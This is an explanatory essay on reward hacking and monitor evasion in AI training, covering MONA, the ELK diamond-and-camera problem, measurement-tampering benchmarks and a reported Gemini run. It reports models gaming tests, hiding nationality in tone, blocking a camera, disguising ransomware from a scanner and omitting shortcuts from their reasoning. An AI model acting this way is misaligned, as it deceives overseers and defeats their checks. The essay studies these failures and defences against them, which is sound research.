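*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", a Google DeepMind training method meant to prevent tricks of this second kind. The paper defines "reward hacking" as behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and "multi-step reward hacking" as reward hacking that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

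In ordinary RL, the agent learns to choose the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ that maximises the reward $r$ for that step plus the expected rewards for all later steps up to $T$:

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA removes the sum and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

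$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In the disk-space example, moving the directory into `tmp` would earn approval only if the overseer saw some use in it. The later deletion adds nothing to the reward for the move, even if the monitor allows the deletion.

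Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent can still make long plans, but only by learning steps that the overseer expects to be useful. It also keeps an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments where cheating was possible, using the same rewards for both.

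In the programming environment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so trivial code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

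In the loan environment, the same model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, but the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Both training methods produced models that almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL exceeded that limit by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

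The monitor failed to stop the cheating, but its penalty probably didn't teach the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, so training reinforced the covert method it was already using.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the task ends when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 for each block and loses 0.01 for each step. If it pushes one block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole and collect the reward for each. If the honest solution took 10 steps and the cheat took 25, the totals would be 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary RL would favour the cheat. MONA gives a step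 no credit for a second block that goes in later, and the agent trained with it didn't learn to block the camera.

Agents were more likely to cheat when they were trained with a longer horizon, meaning that training took more future steps into account. When the overseer's forecasts were noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but at least one horizon still produced good work without cheating. MONA therefore doesn't need an especially accurate overseer, at least in a world this simple.

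These results are good evidence that the mechanism works as intended, but the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three environments to contain a tempting way to cheat. They also had to tell the programming model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve its performance.

### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating returned on the loan task when approval was based on what the action led to, though a developer might expect this to make approval work better. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval score. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen copy towards the decision that matched the applicant's nationality.

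They describe a range of ways to calculate approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer calculates approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent is limited to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The action may look more useful than it is |
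| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing the cheat |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any cheat that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | The result is ordinary RL |

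A developer would choose almost the opposite ordering for a monitor that only blocks actions. Running an action in an accurate copy of the environment gives such a monitor much better evidence than judging the action beforehand. But using that evidence as a training reward also rewards the agent for any trick that makes the result look good.

### The cost of MONA

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary RL, because it doesn't optimise for the total. Sometimes that is an improvement, as with the programming tests. But MONA can also rule out excellent ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played what is now known as Move 37, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have great difficulty producing a move like that.

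MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could use one action to write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

Another example from the paper shows why step size matters. An agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary RL could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not reward the agent for compressing the code in a separate step, since compression doesn't look useful to the overseer. But if the agent compressed and sent the code in one command, and the scanner's verdict counted towards the reward for that command, the agent would be rewarded for the trick immediately.

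Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a model trained for short-sighted rewards might still learn to plan towards goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only stops RL from encouraging multi-step cheating, and can't guarantee that the agent won't cheat for other reasons.

In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could manage those systems with more monitoring. They expected that advice to change as agents became more capable. Agents have since become far more capable, so the case for testing MONA on long, realistic tasks is now stronger.

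### Searching for the world model's mistakes

An agent can also be rewarded for the consequences a world model predicts its actions will have. Training then favours actions whose predicted consequences would be rewarded more than their actual ones.

Suppose every action available to an agent has a true expected harm of 20, and the monitor approves anything with a predicted harm below 10. The predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. A single action passes about 2.3% of the time, because the monitor must underestimate the harm by at least two standard deviations. If the agent can choose among 100 such actions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.977^{100}$, or about 90%, and training can search through far more than 100 actions.

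The forecast's average error hardly matters, because the agent needs to find only one large error to exploit. A developer can make such errors harder to find by retraining the world model on the actions the agent has learned, or by using a cautious estimate of harm that stays high wherever plausible theories give different predictions. Neither method helps with a mistake that all the theories share.

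### The diamond and the camera

Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, a monitor can reward the wrong actions if the forecast covers only what the monitor will observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and ask how to train a model to report what it knows about events that the sensors don't show.

*What does the natural abstraction framework say about elk* describes a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and various defences against thieves. Developers first train a predictor, which takes the video so far and a plan for operating the defences, and predicts the video that will follow. They then train a planner to find plans for which the predicted video ends with the diamond still in place.

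Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video looks the same in both cases, and in both cases the prediction is correct. If $o'$ is the predicted observation and $s'$ the predicted state of the vault, the stolen diamond gives

$$H(o') \approx 0 \quad \text{but} \quad H(s') \text{ is large}$$

where $H$ again measures harm. SafePred and SeerGuard describe the next screen that the agent will see, so they could have the same problem if a developer trained an agent on their verdicts. More cameras would make the deception harder, but a thief with enough skill could deceive them all.

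The predictor must represent the screen in some way, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. So the developers could train a second model, a "reporter", to read the predictor's internal state and answer "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where people know the answer.

But a reporter could learn either of two rules from those cases. It could honestly translate what the predictor represents about the diamond, or it could work out what a person watching the video would say. Both rules give the right answer whenever people can judge correctly, so no amount of such data favours the first. The rules give different answers only when the video misleads people, and those are the cases where the developers need the reporter.

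Christiano and colleagues tested training strategies with a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it would fail. They found such cases for the basic strategy and for a series of improvements. The remaining obstacle is "ontology identification", or finding which parts of the predictor's internal description correspond to human concepts such as "diamond". *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem is solvable only if such a correspondence exists, however alien the rest of the predictor is.

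The aim is only to understand the outcome of the agent's actions, not everything the agent does. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, Ajeya Cotra explains that the thief may use a method beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone. A solution would answer part of Yudkowsky's worry about plans that nobody can check, because people could ask about the result without following the plan.

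The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which checks whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Normally, the image stays the same because the camera keeps picking up light from the same diamond. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but that explanation no longer applies. A method that could detect this difference inside the predictor would flag the theft without a label for it. The method would need a precise definition of "explanation", which the organisation was still working on, and a way to find explanations inside a large model, which it thought might be impossible.

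### Tampering with the measurements

A developer who trains an agent on observed results avoids the world model's errors, but the agent can then earn reward by tampering with the measurements. Tampering is one of many risks for an outcome monitor in deployment, but training rewards it, so the agent learns to do it more often.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, made an early attempt to measure how well tampering can be detected. They define it as the manipulation of several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. They built four datasets:

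- **Diamond in a vault** turns the diamond example into short Python programs. A "robber" and a "protector" change a list that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements check the shine, the hardness and the printed contents.
- **Generated stories** are about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are an auditor's likely findings from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the company's transactions. In one story, the AI plans to forge the website.
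- **Text properties** is a more artificial exercise about whether a text meets a condition, where other edits can imitate the signs that it does.
- **Function correctness** pairs programs with tests. One program should add two numbers but returns twice the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong and no labels show which ones. This split imitates the situation of a developer who understands an agent's early behaviour but understands less of it as training continues. The detector has to give real successes higher scores than fake ones among cases where every measurement looks good.

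One of the better methods used cases where the measurements disagreed. If the vault's contents seem right but the hardness is wrong, someone has probably tampered with something. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal state to recognise such cases, then used it to detect tampering where all the measurements agreed. It beat simple baselines on the first three datasets but was far from perfect on the stories and the text. On function correctness, no method did much better than the baselines.

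The method depends on an agent that sometimes tampers clumsily and leaves inconsistent measurements. A more skilful agent would give the detector fewer examples to learn from. If a developer adds the detector's verdict to the reward, training will favour tampering that the detector misses.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because its models had at most a few billion parameters and the tampering was written into the data, not discovered by an agent. Two years later, in Camera Dropbox, an agent learned through RL to block the sensor that its reward depended on. That supports the worry about incentives, but we can't infer from a small grid how often a capable agent would tamper on real tasks.

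### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google had not intended this, because developers want the reasoning to stay informative.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

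If the 26% is a fair estimate of the increase in shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged progress by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking, because the number of mentioned shortcuts fell from about 89 to about 80.

Google also had a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in it. This makes the penalty a much more likely cause of the silence than training in general. The finding is therefore better supported than the one from the loan experiment, where reversing the penalty changed little. However, the affected run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

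The accident concerns written reasoning, so it is only an analogy for monitors that judge actions, forecasts or results. A model can easily leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still take the same shortcut. Disguising an action is often harder, because the disguised action still has to achieve the same result. To leak a file from the company, for example, an agent still has to send it. But actions can sometimes be easy to disguise too. In the loan experiment, a slight change of tone was enough to carry the forbidden information.

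Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping a second monitor out of training and using it only to check the result. In their programming task, separate tests served this purpose and showed that the code was bad when the measured reward was high.

The second monitor has to have different blind spots from the first. It also loses some of its value if developers discard every version of the agent that it flags, because this selects for versions whose misbehavior it misses. But choosing among ten finished versions creates far less pressure to evade the monitor than training on millions of attempts, so a monitor used this way should stay informative for much longer.
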